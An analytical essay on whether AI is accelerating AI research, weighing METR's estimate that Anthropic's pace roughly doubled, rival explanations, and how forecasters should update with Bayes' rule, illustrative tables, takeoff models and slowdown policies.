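Uncertainty about the pace affects the result more than uncertainty about AI's share. With the share fixed at 80%, the result ranges from 1.24 to 2.6, but with the pace fixed at 1.9, it ranges only from 1.45 to 1.9.

The calculation also mixes two periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, whereas the 80% describes October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If AI's share averaged 60% over the year, its average contribution would be 1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or about 1.5. So 1.7 is a better rough estimate of AI's effect at the end of the period than of its average effect over the year.

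### Ruling out other causes

METR had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising. Improvements get harder to find, and much of the progress in AI depends on growth in training computation, so some other input to research would have had to grow remarkably fast. In effect, METR reasons about the cause by elimination. It considers the factors that could have sped up progress, discounts those that didn't, and credits AI with most of the remaining acceleration. In its headline findings, METR confidently rules out only one rival cause, training computation, and ruling out the others requires more argument.

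More training computation can raise the growth rate only if the computation itself grows faster than before. At about 4.5 points per doubling, as on the ECI, the extra 14 points a year would have required about three more doublings a year, an eightfold annual increase on top of the earlier growth. METR would almost certainly have noticed that in the company's records. But this excludes only training computation. Anthropic might also have given its researchers many more chips for experiments, which would speed up their work with or without AI. Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

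Hiring is unlikely to explain the acceleration, even though the headcounts are redacted. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert uplift to pace, a pace of 1.9 requires algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast as before. If staff time makes up a third of research effort, Anthropic would have needed 2.8³, or about 22 times, as many researchers as its earlier growth would have given it. Even a fifth of the acceleration would have required about two and a half times as many, so hiring could hardly explain that much either. This calculation assumes that all researchers contribute equally, but a few exceptional people might matter more than hundreds of others. Anthropic's records of who produced which advance would help to settle this, but outsiders can't see them.

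New training data is harder to rule out. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data would hold Anthropic back over the following year, but this is weak evidence about whether better data caused the previous year's speed-up. A large supply of new training tasks could raise benchmark scores quickly. It is also unclear whether such a gain would count as AI contributing to AI research. It would be an example of the feedback loop if Claude wrote the tasks, but not if contractors did.

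The most serious rival explanation is a single breakthrough, because one seems to have doubled the pace of progress before. Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 brought both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast, at a time when AI was doing little of the research. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering over the same few months, so it is hard to credit any one change. A new training method might similarly have caused the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025.

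Mythos is the obvious candidate for such a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart with several trend lines. A jump alone doesn't fit once the chart includes the unreleased models, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. Compared with METR's figure of 1.9, this means the jump would very roughly account for 30% of the apparent acceleration, which is not far from the 20% that METR leaves for causes other than AI.

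The two splits are different, however. AI may have helped to build Mythos, so part of the jump could be due to AI. And the steeper slope afterwards could come from whatever new method produced the jump, as seems to have happened with reasoning models. We can tell from the chart that something more than a jump occurred, but not what it was.

The last alternative explanation is heavier training on checkable tasks, which the AECI favours. This could account for part of the rise in scores. However, METR mentions evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The AECI could therefore overstate or understate that growth, although overstatement from training on checkable tasks seems more likely to have got worse since October 2025.

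When METR included models from all developers as a check, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny summarises METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the wider comparison could be misleading. With a pace of 1.4, AI's contribution at 80% would be only 1.32.

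Elimination also has the general weakness that the remainder includes any cause nobody thought of. Economists have faced this problem since the 1950s, when they found that growth in labour and capital left much of economic growth unexplained. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the unexplained part a "measure of our ignorance", though it was natural to credit it to technology. METR allowed for unidentified causes when it stopped at 80%, but outsiders can't reconstruct how it arrived at that number rather than 60% or 90%.

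### What Anthropic's staff reported

Besides ruling out other explanations, METR cites interviews and surveys at Anthropic, which it says are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

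Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual uplift isn't the same as a faster company. By the earlier conversion, even a true uplift of 12 would raise the pace only to about 1.6 under the Cobb–Douglas function, and AI would explain 70% of the acceleration. Without substitution, the pace would be about 1.2, and AI would explain a quarter. If staff also overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the Cobb–Douglas pace would fall to 1.5, and AI would explain 56% of the acceleration.

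The answers are therefore "consistent with a doubling", but also with a much smaller effect. Reaching 80% probably requires AI to have done more than save staff time, for example by designing experiments that use fewer chips. Anthropic's staff told METR that research was speeding up mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic says it redacted the kind of evidence METR had on exactly how that assistance helped.

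### Anthropic's threshold and its own figures

The cause matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as two years' worth of progress in one year. METR found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in the past year, which puts the company almost exactly at the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

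The central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two. If we read METR's confidence interval as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the pace exceeded two. If we count only the acceleration caused by AI, and AI caused 80% of it, the overall pace would have to exceed 2.25, which has about a 20% chance. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would make both probabilities less certain.

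Anthropic had published several estimates of its own by then. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) had found that the company's February risk report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it was small, the survey questions were too coarse, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

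In its next risk report, released in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It had also become less confident about this, because its models were starting to reach the top of its most concrete tests. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged it was "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

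| Document | Speed-up | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Below 2 | Compares research with and without AI |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above | Gives the central estimate |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | A lower bound |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
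| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 | Includes them |

Most of the differences that make the figures look like a steady climb have more ordinary explanations. "At least 1.5" is consistent with all the other figures. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 might mean either that the pace was still rising or that more data gave a better estimate of the same pace.

August's figure compares Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compares capability growth with an earlier period. To convert between them, suppose AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Without AI, capabilities would have grown at 1.18 times the earlier rate instead of 1.9, so AI made them grow about 1.6 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of capability growth, algorithmic progress was 2.8 times the earlier rate with AI and would have been 1.36 times without it. AI would then have made research itself about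 2.1 times as fast. This is close to the private estimate from August, so the two assessments may agree better than the public versions suggest. A company could also report either 1.6 or 2.1 from the same facts.

In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

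### Objections to the assessment

Some people will distrust the report because of its timing. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in and was planning a public share offering later in November that could be the largest ever. Fast progress appeals to investors, and a company whose progress hadn't sped up would have had less reason to ask for an assessment.

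There are decent replies to this. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says that the work with METR began earlier in the year and that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. METR is funded by donations, though it needs continued access from companies. Its conclusions were also partly unflattering, since they implied that Anthropic might have passed one of its own safety thresholds while telling the public otherwise. And according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. The selection effect remains, though, because we don't know what METR would have found at a company that didn't invite it.

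The redactions are a bigger problem. McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it, increasing the risk METR is worried about. That may well justify the redactions as a policy, but forecasters still have to rely on METR's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence. If there was a one in five chance that METR would attribute the speed-up to AI when other causes were responsible, its conclusion has a likelihood ratio of at most 5, however strong the hidden evidence is. A ratio of that size is still useful, but it can't rise until someone else checks the evidence.

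If METR chose the date of the break after seeing the scores, its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is probably too narrow, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices is more informative. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration. An unusually slow earlier period, which METR thinks is possible, would also exaggerate the change.

METR's data also include several unreleased models from 2026, while the only older unreleased model that The Indian Express mentions dates from 2022. If the models in between were all public and METR placed them at their release dates, the unreleased 2026 models would look slightly too good for their dates. Two of them, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that each shares an underlying model with its public counterpart. They score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than those counterparts, or about three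 weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, the two add little independent evidence, and counting them as separate models would make the confidence interval too narrow.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact figure than on the claim that something changed. It would take a badly chosen date, a slow earlier period and benchmarks that overstate progress, all together, to bring 1.9 down to 1, which would mean no acceleration. But the objections could easily bring it down to 1.4. A new training method or a better supply of data could account for most of an acceleration that small, which would weaken the case that AI was the main cause.

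### Evidence from other companies

A finding about one company can't show whether the whole industry sped up. No other leading developer had opened its records to a comparable assessment by the end of November 2026, and the existing data are hard to compare. Naam, whose figures on real work come from OpenAI and Google, complains that Anthropic hasn't released anything of similar detail or quality. The acceleration was therefore measured on benchmarks at one company and the slow growth on real work at another, and either result might have appeared at both if someone had measured it there. The capability update by Kinniment and colleagues can't resolve this because it covers public models.

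Such a comparison would also help show whether AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if AI sped Anthropic up, OpenAI's internal models should show a similar acceleration, perhaps after a delay. If they did, explanations specific to Anthropic, such as a secret breakthrough or a few brilliant hires, would become much less likely, although a method that both companies had adopted could still be responsible. If OpenAI's internal models had stayed on their old trend despite the heavy use of agents, METR's 80% would be hard to defend.

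## Calculating the update

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to combine their starting probabilities with evidence such as METR's. The arithmetic is short, but its inputs are judgements. Forecasters who choose these inputs after seeing the evidence will usually find that it supports what they already believed, so it helps to write the inputs down beforehand.

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the possible futures and give each a starting probability, so that the total is 100%.
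2. For each observation that might arrive, write down how likely it is in each future.
3. When an observation arrives, multiply each future's probability by the likelihood of that observation, then divide by the total.
4. For each future, estimate the chance of reaching some level of capability by various dates, then average these chances with the updated probabilities as weights.

### A worked example

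The probabilities here are illustrative. The forecaster asks which of the three futures will best describe the next five years. The question needs a time limit because every acceleration must end eventually. The example leaves out the possibility that growth never left its old trend, which would need a fourth column.

The forecaster starts with 50% for a fading acceleration, 35% for lasting faster growth and 15% for self-sustaining acceleration. The 15% is slightly above the base rate, to allow for the chance that AI research differs from the past cases.

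| | Fading acceleration | Lasting faster growth | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Likelihood of a rising share of AI-written code | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Updated probability | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Likelihood of a year-long doubling of the pace | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Updated probability | 31% | 45% | 24% |

For the share of code, the products are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.14, which add up to about 0.93. Dividing each by that total gives 49%, 36% and 15%, so the observation barely changes the probabilities.

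The doubled pace matters more. Its likelihood is only 0.2 if the acceleration fades, because many fading accelerations would be too small or too short to double the pace for a whole year. Its likelihood isn't close to 1 in the other futures either, because growth could settle at 1.3 times its old rate, and a loop barely strong enough to sustain itself would speed up slowly at first.

Most of this update comes from the evidence against fading. The evidence favors self-sustaining acceleration over lasting faster growth by a likelihood ratio of only 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. A forecaster who hears that the pace has doubled and concludes that self-sustaining acceleration is about to begin has overlooked the most probable outcome in the table.

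Suppose the forecaster then learns that each unit of research computation has brought larger gains in three successive generations of models. With likelihoods of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.6, this raises the probability of self-sustaining acceleration from 24% to 56%. Suppose instead that new AI agents level off at the same point as older ones on a fresh research problem. With likelihoods of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the probability of self-sustaining acceleration falls from 24% to 8% and that of fading rises to 53%, which more than cancels the effect of the doubled pace.

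The next table repeats the calculation for a more sceptical forecaster and a more confident one. Each cell gives the percentages for fading, lasting and self-sustaining acceleration, in that order. The last two columns are alternatives. One cell adds up to 99 because of rounding.

| Forecaster | Start | After the code share | After the doubled pace | Then gains per unit rise | Or agents level off |
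|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 75 / 22 / 3 | 74 / 23 / 3 | 58 / 36 / 6 | 49 / 30 / 21 | 75 / 23 / 2 |
| Central | 50 / 35 / 15 | 49 / 36 / 15 | 31 / 45 / 24 | 18 / 26 / 56 | 53 / 39 / 8 |
| Confident | 25 / 35 / 40 | 24 / 35 / 41 | 12 / 36 / 52 | 5 / 14 / 81 | 30 / 44 / 25 |

All three forecasters updated correctly on the same evidence, and they still disagree. The code share and the doubled pace together multiply each forecaster's odds of self-sustaining over fading acceleration by about 2.6, so the confident forecaster's odds remain 40 times the sceptic's. More evidence can bring their probabilities close together, but it takes a lot. After the rise in gains per unit of computation, the sceptic would still need another independent observation just as strong to reach 51%.

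### From probabilities to dates

Suppose the forecaster wants to know when AI will reach a level that the old trend would have reached five years from now. The top three rows of the table are again made up, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows progress.

| | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading acceleration | 1% | 5% | 15% | 40% |
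| Lasting faster growth | 2% | 25% | 75% | 95% |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 15% | 65% | 92% | 99% |
| Average, with the starting weights | 3% | 21% | 48% | 68% |
| Average, with the updated weights | 5% | 29% | 61% | 79% |

The updated weights are the central forecaster's 31%, 45% and 24%. The median date moves from about 3.2 years away to about 2.7, or seven months earlier. The forecaster's probability of self-sustaining acceleration has risen by more than half, but the median moves no further because most of the weight was on the other futures before the update and still is. The probability that the target is more than five years away is 21%.

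### Reports that share a source

By mid-November 2026, a forecaster could have read many accounts of the acceleration at Anthropic, but nearly all of them relied on the same internal data. METR published its two reports on the same day and based its review of Anthropic's risk report on the same assessment as its main findings. The acceleration of 1.97 that Brinsa mentions came from one of Anthropic's indicators. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* and the article in ETV Bharat share most of their wording.

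Treating such reports as independent can badly distort the result. If the central forecaster applied the likelihoods for a doubled pace three times rather than once, the probabilities would be 8%, 50% and 42% instead of 31%, 45% and 24%. The forecaster would then consider fading unlikely without having learned anything new.

To avoid this, the forecaster can ask how likely the second report is in each future, given that the first is already out. Once METR has published its findings, a news article about them is equally likely in every future, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. A second team that reanalysed Anthropic's data could catch a mistake in METR's calculations but not a fault in the data, so the ratio for its report would be between 1 and the full value. Figures from inside OpenAI would be much closer to independent evidence.

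Staff surveys are a harder case. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more productive AI must have made Anthropic's researchers if it doubled the pace of progress. She estimates that this doubling would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the productivity uplift is the square of that, or roughly fourfold to ninefold. She raises it to about tenfold because improvements get harder to find while the human workforce grows no faster than before. She says this "lines up surprisingly well" with the twelvefold uplift that staff reported.

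The match is weaker support than it looks, because a reported uplift of 12 would also fit if labour accounted for a third of research effort instead of half. The required uplift would then be the cube of the speedup, or 8 to 27. The surveys are also unreliable. METR had concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A forecaster who has already counted the doubled pace should give the twelvefold figure nearly the same likelihood in every future.

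Agreement among forecasts should also count for less when the forecasts are not independent. Sarma and colleagues argue that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power support one another because all have moved towards earlier dates. But experts read the models, traders read the surveys, and everyone sees the same new AI systems.

### Levels, speeds and accelerations

A single impressive model shows that capability has risen, but it gives little evidence about the growth rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks one data point should hardly change the estimated trend. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might have caught up. It might also have trained Mythos with an unusually large amount of computation, since the model costs about five times as much to use. Todd also considers a feedback loop, but doesn't think it explains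 the jump.

A one-off increase in computation brings future capabilities forward. At about 4.5 ECI points per doubling, a fivefold increase adds about 10 points, or eight months of progress at 15 points a year, if none of it was already part of the trend. The company couldn't repeat that increase every few months, so a forecaster who fitted a new growth rate through the jump would wrongly project the one-off gain into every later year.

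Even if the growth rate has doubled, a forecaster can go wrong by assuming it will keep doubling. Suppose a company made as much progress in the past year as it used to make in two. At that speed, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the speed keeps doubling every year, they will bring 4 + 8 + 16, or 28.

Compounding also magnifies any error in the measured pace. The Indian Express quotes METR's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace. Over three years, that range gives 4.5 to 8.4 years of progress at the old pace if the speedup stays constant, and 11 to 91 years if it compounds every year.

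Cotra says that, if acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation depends on compounding, which self-sustaining acceleration predicts, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the worked example, where it gets a weight of 24%. Using it as the whole forecast means setting that weight to 100%.

### News that was already expected

A forecaster's current probability should already reflect the news that the forecaster expects. Suppose the probability of self-sustaining acceleration is 24%, and there is a 90% chance that a coming report will confirm a faster pace. If confirmation would raise the probability to 25%, failure to confirm it must lower it to 15%, because the two outcomes have to average 24%:

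0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 15% = 24%

The report can't raise the probability above 24/0.9, or about 27%, however dramatic it is. Someone who expects good evidence and plans to raise the forecast when it arrives should raise it now.

METR's findings were partly known before they appeared. According to Cotra, Anthropic had said earlier that week, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's system cards had already given figures of at least 1.5 and then 1.7. Mowshowitz made only minor updates on METR's figure of 1.9 because he had made the major ones earlier. A forecaster who had ignored the earlier figures was right to make a large update in November, but one who had made a full update on each of them and then another on 1.9 was counting much of the same growth three times.

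### Doubtful evidence and doubtful models

The worked example assumes that the pace doubled, but forecasters only have a report that it did. Bot Mutiny notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, so the pace may have risen by much less. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance that it doubled can do the calculation twice, once assuming it did and once assuming it didn't, and average the results with weights of 70% and 30%.

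| | Fading acceleration | Lasting faster growth | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the pace doubled | 31% | 45% | 24% |
| If it did not | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Average, 70% to 30% | 39% | 41% | 20% |

The middle row uses what remains of each likelihood (0.8, 0.6 and 0.5). The uncertainty reverses almost half of the increase in the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. Lasting faster growth is still the most probable future, but only slightly more probable than fading.

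The likelihoods are just as open to doubt. If the forecaster had assigned the doubled pace likelihoods of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the probability of self-sustaining acceleration would have risen only to about 18%. With 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, it would have reached 39%. Both sets are defensible, so a reported 24% means roughly "between a sixth and two-fifths, depending on assumptions".

It is worth keeping some probability for unlisted futures, such as one in which AI gets much better at mathematics and software but hardly improves at anything else. If the forecaster gives these futures 10% and the observation is more likely under them than under any listed future, their probability will rise above 10%, which is a sign that the list needs revising.

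Forecasters can also test their models. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past capability scores, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Forecasters who write down likelihoods can similarly check them against what happens over time. If events with a stated likelihood of 20% keep happening half the time, the stated likelihoods are too low and the conclusions drawn from them are unreliable.

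### Why the dates stay uncertain

Even a forecaster who knew that the loop was self-sustaining would be very uncertain about when progress would become extremely fast. In the illustration by Li and colleagues, the returns to research (*r*) have a 0.74 probability of exceeding 1. When they do, the median time to infinity is 17 months, but 15% of these cases take over five years and 7% take over ten.

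The long waits come from values of *r* just above 1. Without random variation, the wait in this model is

wait = 1 / (β × (*r* − 1) × *g*)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *g* is the starting growth rate. With Li and colleagues' values (a β of 1.01 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months), the formula gives these waits:

| Returns to research (*r*) | Wait |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months |
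| 1.4 | 16 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.05 | 11 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |

When *r* is 1.4, doublings of efficiency soon become very short. When *r* is 1.01, each doubling takes more than 99% as long as the one before, so growth accelerates too slowly to notice for decades. Each time the distance between *r* and 1 halves, the wait for very short doublings doubles, and it has no upper limit. When the wait is already short, a higher *r* can cut only months from it. The distribution therefore has a long tail toward longer waits.

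The cases that take over five years have *r* between 1 and about 1.11. That band is narrow but well within the range of published estimates, so it gets a fair amount of the probability. Li and colleagues prove that the tail is heavy enough to make the average wait infinite, although every case with *r* above 1 ends in finite time. Forecasters should therefore give a median and a range instead of an average.

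The 17-month figure also excludes the 26% of cases in which *r* is 1 or less and the model never reaches infinity. With those cases included, the median is about 27 months.

Luck adds further uncertainty. When *r* is fixed at 1.39 and each step of progress doubles efficiency, Li and colleagues find that the model reaches infinity after 10 to 32 months in nine cases out of ten. With steps of 1%, the range is only 16 to 18 months. Learning the exact value of *r* would remove the long tail, but it wouldn't produce a precise date unless progress also came in small steps.

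All of these waits start once AI does all the research, which it wasn't doing in late 2026. A real forecast would have to add the time until it does.

### Whether evidence can separate a loop from a plateau

Jang, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, raises the more basic objection that no evidence available in advance can settle whether AI research will become a runaway loop or reach a plateau. The essay draws on a workshop report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *When AI Builds AI*, which found that both sides can explain away results that don't fit their view. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect fast progress can blame the software that connects it to the computer. If AI automates more research tasks, those who expect a plateau can reply that these were the easy ones and that progress on them only brings the next obstacle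 closer.

Philosophers call this underdetermination. Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, because every prediction also relies on background assumptions, and a failed prediction doesn't show which part was wrong. Jang gives the example of two planets that strayed from their predicted orbits. For Uranus, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. For Mercury, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

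The objection is right that evidence may not decide the matter in time, but a forecaster can update without decisive evidence. In the worked example, no observation rules out any future, yet the probability of self-sustaining acceleration ranges from 8% to 56% depending on what is observed. Jang also grants that some evidence is better than the rest, and lists the indicators the workshop suggested. One is a set of research benchmarks that goes from engineering to having ideas to setting strategy. AI systems are likely to succeed at engineering in every future, but success at strategy would remove a bottleneck that many forecasts of a plateau depend on.

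A hypothesis should also lose probability when its supporters have to explain away a result. Vulcan was a reasonable guess at first, but it became less probable each time astronomers searched for it and found nothing. Similarly, suppose a sceptic expects a plateau to begin within five years and thinks each year equally likely. Three years without a plateau would have only a 40% chance under the sceptic's hypothesis but would be nearly certain under a strong loop, so the odds should move towards the loop by a factor of about 2.5. If the sceptic then says the plateau will come later than the original forecast allowed, that is a new hypothesis and needs its own, presumably lower, starting probability. The same applies to an optimist who keeps calling a bottleneck temporary.

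Sceptics who won't say when the plateau will come, and optimists who won't say when the bottleneck will clear, avoid losing any odds. But they also make no predictions, so nobody can use their views to plan.

Even a modest shift can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $5 million loss if the acceleration turned out to be self-sustaining. It is worth buying if the probability of self-sustaining acceleration is above 20%. The central forecaster would turn it down at 15% and buy it at 24%, even though the acceleration is still more likely to fade.

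Waiting for certainty may also take too long. In Li and colleagues' model with doubling-sized steps, a response that takes twelve months to prepare has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their illustration begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late for such a response. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are.

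### Forecasts with and without a slowdown

Companies and governments can act on forecasts of rapid progress. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a 30 November essay in which Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

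How much this would slow the loop depends on how long each round of development takes. Suppose a round takes four months, the next round can't begin without the new model, and each round still brings the same gain despite the wait. A 14-day wait would make each round about 11% longer and slow growth by about a tenth. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make each round 49% to 74% longer and slow growth by 33% to 42%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

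A waiting period can slow an acceleration without ending it, however. In the version of Li and colleagues' model with a fixed delay between an improvement and its use, lengthening the delay from three months to five and a half means the total number of doublings takes nearly a year to double instead of about six months. They also consider a company that assigns some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. If it always diverts half of them, the 17 months in their simplest calculation become about 44. To turn the acceleration into steady exponential growth, the company would have to divert a growing share, reaching 47% at ten times today's capability and 85% at a thousand times.

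A single forecast that averages over these possibilities hides what the forecaster thinks about AI. Suppose one forecaster gives a 61% chance of reaching a target within three years without a slowdown and 35% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. Another gives 53% and 33%, and thinks a slowdown is only 10% likely. Both have an overall forecast of 51%, though they disagree about both the technology and the politics. If Congress rejects a slowdown, the first forecaster should go up to 61% and the second only to 53%.

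Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind because decision-makers can't learn from an overall probability what their choices would change. Separate forecasts are also easier to judge afterwards. If a warning of rapid progress leads to a slowdown and progress is then slow, the overall forecast looks wrong, even though the forecast for a world without a slowdown may have been right.

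Forecasters also have to specify who slows down in the condition. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only Anthropic delayed, it might lose the lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a given level of capability. If every American company waited, that date would change more, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are at most six to twelve months behind.

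## How forecasters have revised their expectations

Forecasters' updates are easier to judge if they said beforehand how they would react to the evidence. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 18 people to do this. Eight were experts who had done technical research on AI or had experience forecasting it. The other ten were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions.

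### Updates written down in advance

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR measured progress by growth in effective compute, which is the factor by which a team would have to increase an older model's training computation to match a newer model without new algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computation, and its algorithms needed half as much computation for the same result, effective compute would have grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast only if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

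The participants also said what they would think if AI reached certain milestones. The table gives the median chance of the threefold acceleration.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms people on day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More than 50% | Some much more sceptical |

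If AI systems succeeded at month-long projects, the superforecasters' odds would rise by a factor of about 2.5. Success on day-long tasks would barely change the odds, mainly because many participants already expected it by 2027. One participant also doubted that the day-long tasks required much of the novelty and open-ended planning that real research does.

The experts' median barely changed, even for month-long projects. They may have already thought success very likely, or expected a chip shortage to limit progress regardless of what AI could do. The median can also stay the same when individuals revise their forecasts in opposite directions. METR concluded that month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups, but it called the results only suggestive because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

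METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026, but that doesn't settle the question. The two-year period would have to begin by the start of 2027. If the pace were twice the baseline then and grew at a constant percentage rate, it would have to reach about 4.3 times the baseline by the end of 2028 to average three times. The result also depends on which baseline is used. The ECI rose only about 8 points a year before April 2024, so Anthropic's 29 points a year would already be more than three times as fast. However, points on the index may not correspond neatly to effective compute, and a judge would have to decide how to compare them.

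### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in public more often than most. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI agents speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion in 2027. The group forecasts several milestones:

- With an automated coder, the leading AI company would sooner fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
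- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is close to what Cotra calls parity.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Date of revision | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median moves from 2027 to 2028 |
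| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | The group's new model gives dates 3–5 years later than its old one |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland's median moves from about 2030 to 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario, and that other members expected later dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the forecast back further, in significant part because it lowered the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all of it. If METR's November finding is right, that estimate should have gone up instead.

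*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four reasons for moving back towards earlier dates. The forecasters switched to METR's revised time horizons and added data on three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

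The last of these changes, cutting the requirement from three years to one, wasn't a measurement. It removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. His median moved by about a year and a half, so roughly a third of the shift may have come from a new opinion about what coding automation requires.

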